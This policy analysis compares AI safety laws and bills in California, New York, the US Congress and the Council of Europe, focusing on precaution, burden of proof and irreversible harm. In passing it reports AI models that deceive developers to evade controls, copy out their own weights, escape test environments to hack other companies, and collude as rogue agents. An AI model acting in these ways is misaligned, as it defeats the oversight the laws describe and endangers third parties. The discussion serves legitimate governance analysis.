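Newsom's veto message had asked for a solution based on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues responded partly by widening what counts as evidence. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine often means randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that standard, so they also accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

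The nuclear weapon example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because physicists can calculate what a nuclear weapon will do, while nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do. But the general point still holds, and it is a good reply to the opponents of SB 1047 who dismissed every harm without a precedent as speculation.

California's expert report divides AI risks into two groups, as the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 does. The first group has clear evidence and includes scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations. The second has unclear but growing evidence and includes AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought the harms in the second group were decades away, while others, looking at the same evidence, thought society-wide harm could come within months.

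The evidence is weaker for most of the harms that might be both huge and permanent. A rule like the Rio Declaration's would matter for these harms, because a legislator who waited for firm evidence would act on scams before engineered diseases.

Some of the evidence was already getting stronger in 2025. Between the draft and final versions of the report, Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Those models are now well behind the frontier, but Anthropic's decision is still a good example of precaution by a company, because it acted without waiting to establish that the model was dangerous.

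However, Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old problems. But the comparison is hard to make for a capability nobody has used yet, and it gives no extra weight to a harm for being permanent.

Where evidence is thin, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy mainly recommends producing more of it through public disclosure, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents. This should work well for harms that start small, because a regulator can learn from fifty minor accidents what a major one would look like. It works less well if the first clear incident is the catastrophe. Testing and simulation are supposed to cover that case, so a lot depends on how good they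 are, and the report calls current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc".

### What the historical cases say about waiting

The California Report uses three historical examples to show the harm delay can cause. The first is the internet, whose early designers wrote its protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control despite his attempt to stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of all connected machines. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and the California Report says they were effectively "locked in" by the time the internet had become a commercial network.

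This argument is about irreversibility, although it doesn't use the word. The design became permanent, and the damage followed from that. Preston's definition of irreversible harm would probably cover this case, since engineers can add security to an old network only with enormous effort and expense. The authors conclude that opportunities to legislate don't last forever. They add that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, the cost of doing nothing now is "extremely high", though they say they are uncertain whether those people are right.

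The second history is tobacco. Researchers had good evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed it, but in public the companies stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The word "irreversible" appears here, but it describes the damage to the companies' reputations. It would fit the public health consequences better, since smokers died, but those are described only as "devastating".

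The third is the oil industry. A study for the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63–83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say that the industry's internal documents described "speculative yet potentially irreversible consequences". They also cite the Stern Review, a study for the British government that estimated the long-term cost of ignoring climate change at 5% of GDP a year or more and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%.

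The tobacco and oil cases support disclosure more strongly than they support precaution. In both, companies had the evidence and hid it, so a law that forced them to publish it would have removed much of the public's doubt. With frontier AI, much of the doubt is real. A company that publishes everything it knows may still not know whether its next model could help someone start an epidemic. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy says it is not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and some commenters on the draft pointed out that these companies already publish a lot about safety voluntarily. The internet case is closer to the problem that the Rio Declaration addresses, but even there researchers had identified the weaknesses long before the Morris worm exploited them.

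The report's shorter section on regulation that worked includes the example of seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government made belts compulsory in new cars in 1968. People died because of the delay, but carmakers could fit a belt as easily in 1968 as in 1959. Delay does more harm when it also makes the remedy unavailable, as it did with the internet's protocols.

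### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw behind the veto comes from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. According to the report, acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting might "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities and the associated risks increase suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues quote this passage, and the committee's staff quoted it twice in their analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

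The passage says that mitigation, meaning steps to reduce the risk, might become "impossible". It doesn't say that the resulting damage would be irreversible. A town that puts off building a flood wall until the river has risen may be too late to prevent a flood, but it may still be able to repair the houses by the summer. If the flood also washed away the only copy of the town's records, that damage would be irreversible.

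The dilemma also comes without a rule for resolving it. It only describes the downside of each mistake, whereas Principle 15 is against delay once the damage could be serious or irreversible. A legislator can therefore quote the dilemma in favour of a strong law, a weak law or another year of research. The committee's staff quoted it in favour of what they called a "light-touch approach".

Their choice of disclosure makes sense as a way out of the dilemma. It is a small burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and it produces the evidence for a stricter law if the danger is real. But the dilemma remains if capabilities leap ahead suddenly, because the state may then get the evidence too late to use it.

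The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that had opposed SB 1047, also objected to the lighter SB 53. It said that companies could face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The staff conceded in the July analysis that experts disagreed considerably about models that deceive or escape, partly because the evidence was limited, though growing.

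Two findings about AI and weapons are alarming, but neither is quite evidence for SB 53. In one, MIT students with no specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and ways to make them, within an hour. The exercise did not show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work. In the other, from 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. That system was a specialised tool, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models above a very high threshold of computing power.

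### "Irreversible" in the committee's analyses

The July analysis uses the word "irreversible" once, where the staff quote the California Report's passage on the oil industry to argue for independent audits. They wrote that audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis if governments had introduced them earlier, and that accountability for AI "should not hinge on a catastrophic safety incident". Senator Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to an amendment that would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030.

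This was the closest the idea came to affecting the bill, since a precautionary argument from irreversible damage supported a particular duty. But the duty did not depend on irreversibility. Auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan, whatever kind of harm the plan covered.

The audits had been removed from the bill by September. A second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, preceded a hearing on 11 September. The committee kept the evidence dilemma but no longer needed the passage about the oil industry, and cutting that passage removed the word "irreversible". The committee now called the bill "very light-touch".

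### What the act's findings took from the experts

In the act's statement of reasons, the California Legislature praises the working group's "sound principles" in finding (c) and repeats the first of them, with a small change, in finding (d). The experts wrote that policy should balance benefits and "material risks", and the Legislature changed this to "the potential for material risks". The July draft had kept the experts' wording.

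The findings may omit the warning of irreversible harm because whoever drafted them worked only from the headings of the experts' principles, without considering irreversibility. Five findings closely follow the headings of five of the eight principles, those on balance, incentives, transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. None of the five uses the explanatory text beneath its heading, which is where the warning appears.

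SB 53's findings omit the report's second principle, on using evidence beyond observed harms, and its third, on how early choices shape later options. Those two principles contain most of the experts' case for acting before the evidence is complete. The findings also omit the eighth principle, on how to set thresholds.

Finding (j) comes closest to a statement of precaution. It says that unless developers build advanced AI with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", there is concern that it could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. "Precaution" here has its everyday meaning of careful behavior, in this case by a company. The finding doesn't set out how the state should decide when scientists disagree. The word appears only once more in these parts of the act, also in an everyday sense, where the state's Office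 of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to keep certain confidential reports from people who have no need to see them.

The July draft of the same finding began with "There is growing evidence that", which the act replaced with "there is concern that". The change weakens the factual claim. Perhaps by accident, it also moves the finding a little closer to the Rio Declaration, because a law based on concern allows for more uncertainty than one based on evidence. An EU court would ask what supported the concern. Finding (o) offers a basis by citing the California Report and testimony at legislative hearings.

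That citation gives a court some reason to consult the report when a term in the act is unclear. But a Californian judge would have much less to rely on than the judge in *Telstra*, who had a statute that spelled out the full Rio formula. The report mentions irreversible harm only once, without defining it, under a principle about balance, and the judge would still need a provision in the act that this mention could help to interpret.

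### A "foreseeable and material risk"

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

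- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, which puts the experts' idea of marginal risk into law. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It has no test for how long the harm would last, though its thresholds for deaths and dollar damage might still cover irreversible harm.

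"Foreseeable" is a standard term in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A shopkeeper who leaves water on the floor can foresee that a customer may slip, so they must mop it up or put out a sign. Finding (p) uses the same vocabulary when it says that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". It mentions the scale of the risks but not how permanent the damage would be.

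Negligence law overlaps with the precautionary principle because neither requires certainty about harm. A hospital can foresee that a dirty instrument may cause an infection without knowing which patient will catch it. Similarly, a developer could hardly call an AI-assisted biological attack unforeseeable just because no one has carried one out, especially since the act names that danger in its findings.

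Scientists might disagree, for example, about whether a new model could guide a novice through making a virus. Under *Telstra*, a scientifically plausible minority view would be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. SB 53's definition has no such rule and, like SB 1047's ban on release, does not say how to weigh disagreement among experts. The company makes the first judgement, using thresholds it wrote.

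A company could choose to be stricter than SB 53 requires. Its published framework must describe how it sets its thresholds and incorporates international standards, and the act requires it to comply with that framework. A developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice could therefore bind itself to the Code's criterion for harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" by copying it into its Californian framework. SB 53 would still allow other companies to leave the criterion out.

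The definition was broader in the July draft, which covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. Deaths from a series of attacks that killed ten people each could therefore have been counted together. The draft also covered a model that only assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the final law requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. The committee broadened the definition in one way, by lowering the required number of deaths and injuries from 100 to 50.

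### When the theft of a model counts

On irreversibility, the drafts differ most in how they treat stolen model weights, which nobody can reliably recall. In the July draft, any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights was a critical safety incident that the developer had to report to the state. (Exfiltration means copying them out.) The act adds the qualifier "that results in death or bodily injury".

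| Event | July draft, with the committee's amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test | Always | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
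| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Always | Not listed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Always | Always |

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March and the company discovers this two days later. Under the July draft, it would have had until 18 March to tell the Attorney General. Under the act, the theft alone requires no report. If someone uses the copy in November to attack a hospital's computers and a patient is hurt as a result, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of learning of it. By then, eight months after the theft, the weights could be on many machines. The company may also never find out that the attackers used its model.

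The act's faster procedure for emergencies doesn't fill this gap. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, this applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't qualify until someone has died or been hurt. So a company that knew the thieves were planning an attack would have no duty under this clause to warn anybody. Under the July version, the theft would have qualified at once, and the 24-hour rule would have applied.

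Under SB 53, a model that deceived its developer and copied out its own weights could count as a critical safety incident before anyone was injured, if the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a person stole the same weights, the theft would not count until someone was injured. It is hard to see why it should matter to the people at risk who took the weights.

The theft of a model's weights is irreversible, and any injuries come later. A warning in between is useful because a hospital or a power company can still prepare. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given a developer three days to report stolen weights, and the EU Code normally allows five. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but the state may not hear about a theft when that security fails.

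There is a fair argument for narrowing the July wording. It was so broad that an engineer opening the wrong folder would have counted as "unauthorized access", and a company might have filed dozens of pointless reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because earlier reporting systems in other fields collected so many reports that officials missed the important ones.

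But the legislature could have solved this by requiring reports of completed thefts, which are presumably rare, and not of mere access. The same experts also say that a good reporting system reveals "near misses". The committee's staff still wrote in the September analysis that the system was meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", although by then most of its categories covered only incidents in which someone had already been hurt.

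### The reasons on record

According to the September analysis, the bill "has since been narrowed" to "address opposition concerns". The analysis lists thirteen examples, including the removal of the audits and the limiting of some critical safety incidents to "those that actually result in harm". The list doesn't identify who objected to which provision.

In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents complained that the bill's definitions were vague and contradictory, and asked the legislature to remove unclear triggers for reporting. On incidents, they objected that a developer cannot monitor a model after another company has modified it. That is a reasonable objection to reporting some incidents, but it hardly applies to a theft from the developer's own servers. In the letters that the Assembly committee printed, nobody asked that thefts count only once someone was injured.

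Neither analysis contains a reason for leaving out the warning of irreversible harm, or any sign that someone proposed including it. The findings in the July draft already lacked the warning, so the September compromise can't explain the omission. The copied headings are the most likely explanation, but they don't prove what the drafters intended.

The act also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This duty does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so a proposal to count stolen weights again would have to come from elsewhere.

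## New York's RAISE Act and the federal bills before the US Congress

In June 2025, nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the New York legislature passed a bill with a similar ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under an agreement to amend it, and the amended act follows California's SB 53, which has no such ban. Bills in Congress have instead become stricter. A Senate bill of September 2025 would require developers to submit their models for federal testing, and one that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026 would forbid a model's release until a regulator approves it.

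### The release ban New York passed and then dropped

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered some models made by distillation (training a small model with the help of a larger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

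The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 summarises the original definition of critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in damage. That is clearer than SB 1047, which never specified how many deaths amounted to "mass casualties". But the threshold depends only on the severity of the harm, not on whether it can be reversed. A cyberattack that cost New York's banks $2 billion could count even if they restored every account within days. An accident that permanently disabled sixty people would not count unless it also caused over $1 billion in damage.

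Under the June text, a large developer could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state attorney general could have sued it for misjudging. As in SB 1047, the phrase "unreasonable risk" doesn't settle what should happen when competent researchers disagree. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what the phrase meant. This is a little overstated, since a judge would have made the final decision, but a company about to release a model can't wait for a court ruling.

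Hochul also objected that the bill was vague. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Newsom had asked for more evidence about where AI was heading, but Hochul's complaint was about drafting and could apply to a law on any subject, so we can infer very little from it about whether she thinks a state should act while the science is unsettled.

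The AGORA database of AI laws lists the ban in its entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, dated 19 December 2025, so the ban was in the text that Hochul signed. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendments passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026, Hochul signed them on 27 March, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, the act is therefore enacted but not yet in force.

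### What the amended act requires

The amended act uses SB 53's vocabulary of catastrophic risk and, like SB 53, mainly requires companies to write down and publish how they address such risks. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the main duties. Developers must assess the potential for catastrophic risk, protect their models against theft and respond to safety incidents. They must also review their plans every year and publish a justification for any change within 30 days.

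A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, and lowers the fines. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the agreement between Hochul and the legislature also lets a developer state the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unrelated company has modified. California's Chamber of Commerce had complained about that problem.

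The RAISE Act's incident reports don't have to say whether the damage can be reversed, though an official who hears about an escaped model would want to know whether the developer can still recover it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the required contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could mention in the description that the damage was permanent.

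Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries would give the state a chance to ask questions while a model is still used only inside the company, but they don't by themselves give it the power to stop the model's use or release.

The new office has broad power to make rules, so it might introduce irreversibility by rule, by asking developers to explain how they treat harms they could not undo. It probably could not restore the release ban that way, because the legislature removed it.

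### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: testing without a power to refuse

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The duty to participate would depend on the computing power used to train a model, regardless of the harm the model might do.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* begins with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that, like a finding, imposes no duty. It refers to "significant risks" in areas including national security, public safety, civil liberties, the job market and the country's ability to compete. The list is much broader than SB 53's, and it mixes harms that could be permanent with others that usually aren't. For example, a town that loses 2,000 office jobs may be in serious trouble,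 but it may replace them within a few years.

The bill would require developers to submit information to the department before deploying a system, because the risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", according to the sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would submit the models themselves for testing before they reach the market. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says fines for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, and the department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme.

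None of this requires evidence that a particular model is dangerous. The computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 are similar, because they impose duties based on a model's size. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, points out that the department would gain no regulatory oversight of developers or their systems. On that reading, a company that cooperated fully would not need approval to release a model, even one that had done badly in every test.

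The same commentary calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties, and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. That seems fairly likely, because the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year, and officials who had just seen a model fail would probably not recommend leaving it unregulated. The bill's last recorded step was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

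### Three proposals that would let the government stop a model

By December 2026 Congress had three newer, competing proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, a publication on AI policy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so New York and California could keep theirs.

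The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these federal bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July 2026, after an earlier draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft required companies to publish how they handled catastrophic risks "rather than requiring government approval before deployment".

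The July bill kept this approach and added an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", with this power as "a big stick attached". *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the power also covered models the developer was using only internally. The Secretary could in principle act against a model before its release, but the developer could carry on until the Secretary decided to act.

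The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model in the July version as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. The bill was introduced as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in House committees. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

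Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest rules on releasing models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a "full-on licensing regime", under which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff's office says in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the bill is aimed at "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

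The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three overall. The government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

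| Proposal | What triggers the duty or power | What the government could do before harm is proved | Status in December 2026 | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Sue a developer over the release | Amended in March 2026 | Hunton and BillTrack50 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Size of the model and developer; catastrophic risk | Require a published safety plan and regular reports | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine and IRMI |
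| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Computing power used in training | Require testing before deployment | In a Senate committee | U.S. Senate and Legisletter |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | Block it | Proposed in the House | Summary by Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | Withhold approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Summary by Hashim and colleagues |
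| SAFE AI Act | Deployment of a frontier model | Test it, hold it to federal standards, block its release | Discussion draft | Summary by Hashim and colleagues |

### Serious, immediate and existential

The sponsors mostly base their case on how serious or imminent the danger is. The House members' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), contains neither the word "precaution" nor any form of "irreversible". Jacobs describes the draft's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

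Jacobs was speaking to the press, so the phrase isn't necessarily the legal test. If it were, it would be narrower than Rio's trigger, because a harm would have to be both serious and immediate, even if it was irreversible. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that might help a group produce a new crop disease after two years of work. Publication would be irreversible from the first day, but few people would call the disease immediate.

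Senator Schiff comes closer to arguing that the harm would be permanent. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he recalls hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind" and says "we can't wait". But he cites extinction as a reason to have a law, as the Californian staff did in their analysis of SB 1047. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the duty to seek approval depends on how advanced the model is, with no separate test for whether its harms would last.

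The provision that best fits an argument from irreversibility is in the SAFE AI draft. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body in the Commerce Department, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a given level of "meaningful human oversight". Developers increasingly use AI to do the research that produces the next AI, which is called recursive self-improvement when each generation helps build a better one. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

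A speed limit of this kind makes most sense if a mistake might be impossible to correct. If people could always switch off a bad model and return to the previous one, they could let the research run and correct mistakes as they appeared. The argument for slowing down is close to Sunstein's idea that irreversibility is a reason to keep options open while knowledge improves. This reasoning applies even if the draft doesn't mention irreversibility.

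### Who loses when the tests are inconclusive

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose two laboratories have tested a new model. One thinks it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but the other found that it gets a crucial step wrong. Settling the disagreement would take four months of work, and the company wants to release the model on Monday.

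Under New York's amended act, the company has to publish its safety plan and follow it. If the plan allows a release on the available evidence, the company can release the model. Under the June 2025 text, the company would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the decision was wrong. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy run another test, but the company could release the model whatever the result.

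The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block the model if it was dangerous. But an official would have to use that power, and the disagreement between the laboratories is a good argument for not blocking the model yet. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, and nobody would have to prove that it was dangerous to keep it off the market until then.

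Requiring approval before release is the strongest form of precaution short of an outright ban, even if a bill never uses the word, because the developer has to convince someone else that the model is safe enough, and doubt counts against release. Principle 15 is much weaker, since it only bars governments from using doubt as an excuse for delaying protective measures. The World Charter for Nature is the closest match among the environmental texts. It says risky activities "should not proceed" while their effects are not fully understood.

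Prior approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer earlier than *Telstra* does. Under *Telstra*, the developer had to disprove a threat of serious or irreversible damage only after someone had shown that it was scientifically plausible. In a licensing regime, the legislature has already decided that question for a whole class of products, so even a company with a harmless model has to apply.

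Drug approval works in much the same way. A company has to run trials before it can sell a new heart pill, and the regulator doesn't have to show first that the pill has harmed anyone. If the trials are inconclusive, the company can't sell it. People accept this mainly because the regulator has a fairly good idea of what a convincing trial looks like. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether an AI model is safe.

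How precautionary the MONITOR Act would be depends a lot on what its regulator required developers to show before approving a model. The regulator could demand strong evidence that a model will not help anyone commit mass murder, or it could approve every model not already known to have done so. Under the second standard, approval would be a formality, and doubt would again count in the developer's favour.

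The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework built around a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI cannot block a model, and the developer can release it if CAISI misses the deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, developers could release the models it understood least before testing was finished, because those models would take the longest to test.

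The SAFE AI draft is harder to classify because it divides the burden between developers and government. Its federal standards for models put some of the burden on developers, and Maloy defends the bill by saying that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. But to block a release, the Secretary would need someone in government to conclude that the model is too dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues summarise the two proposals, SAFE AI's evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, while MONITOR's approval applies to release. The earlier test is an advantage because release could be too late for a model that might escape its developer's control.

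Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would put the burden almost entirely on the government. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In the example of the two laboratories, the company would have a strong case for releasing on Monday, because a danger that experts dispute and that would take a novice months to bring about is hard to call imminent.

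An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replies that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This criticism seems right about the burden of proof, because a power that officials can use only once a disaster is foreseeable and imminent leaves little room for precaution.

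### Objections to prior approval

An approval regime gives a few officials a lot of power over products that may be harmless. The Reason Foundation's complaint about discretion in New York would apply more strongly to a federal licence, because an official could delay a model without first convincing a judge. In their announcement, the House sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process", and Jacobs calls the emergency power "targeted". Those are fair aims, but due process usually means that officials must give reasons and developers can appeal, and an appeal can take longer than a model stays competitive.

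The Institute for Security and Technology warns that compulsory evaluation is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In a true approval regime, the same shortage would also delay the release of developers' finished models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals address this by relying on independent verification organisations for the testing, which spreads the work but raises the question of who pays them. Anthropic's draft would let the labs pay, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results.

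Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model could help find a treatment for a fatal disease, some patients will die during a six-month review that turns out to have been unnecessary. Defenders of approval can answer that the treatment will still be available after the review, while an engineered epidemic could not be reversed. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the patients' deaths are irreversible too, and a regulator that weighs irreversible harm would have to count them.

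Sponsors have tried to limit the burden on smaller companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes the July bill's backers as saying that it avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" by covering only developers that spend substantially on AI research and development. This addresses the worry about start-ups fairly well, but it doesn't lighten the burden on large developers, and the bill wouldn't cover a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

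The sponsors of the 2026 bills point to actual events, whereas opponents of SB 1047 could dismiss the dangers as speculative fiction. Jacobs says that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Schiff writes of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition cited a summer of incidents involving several AI agents at once. The coalition asked the Senate for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment, including internal use.

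These incidents strengthen the case for regulation but make it less dependent on the precautionary principle. If models have already hacked other companies, a legislator who wants to prevent more hacking needs only the ordinary duty to prevent known harm. The incidents are weaker evidence about the risk of an engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control. A legislator still has to argue from incomplete knowledge about those, as the letter does when it calls the risks "plausibly existential".

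People who want stronger rules object to the SAFE AI draft's timetable. Hashim and colleagues point out that the draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. Until then the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency powers, which Jacobs says are for dangers that are already serious and immediate.

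## The Council of Europe convention and Brazil's AI bill

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and Brazil's AI bill cover AI in general, not frontier models specifically. The convention grades risks by severity and probability and does not mention precaution or reversibility. Brazil's original 2023 bill used both ideas, and one article combined them in a single rule.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. LexBlog lists the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan among the signatories. Signatories must still ratify the treaty to become parties. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces a proposed decision that would take this step for the EU.

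### Severity and probability in Article 16

Article 16 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must "take due account of the severity and probability of potential impacts" and include monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Under Article 1, severity and probability also determine how demanding a party's measures have to be.

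The words "precaution", "irreversible" and "reversible" do not appear in the convention's preamble or in the articles that set out the parties' duties. Article 16 covers potential as well as actual impacts, so a government need not wait until someone is harmed. But it has no rule for cases where experts cannot agree on how likely an impact is.

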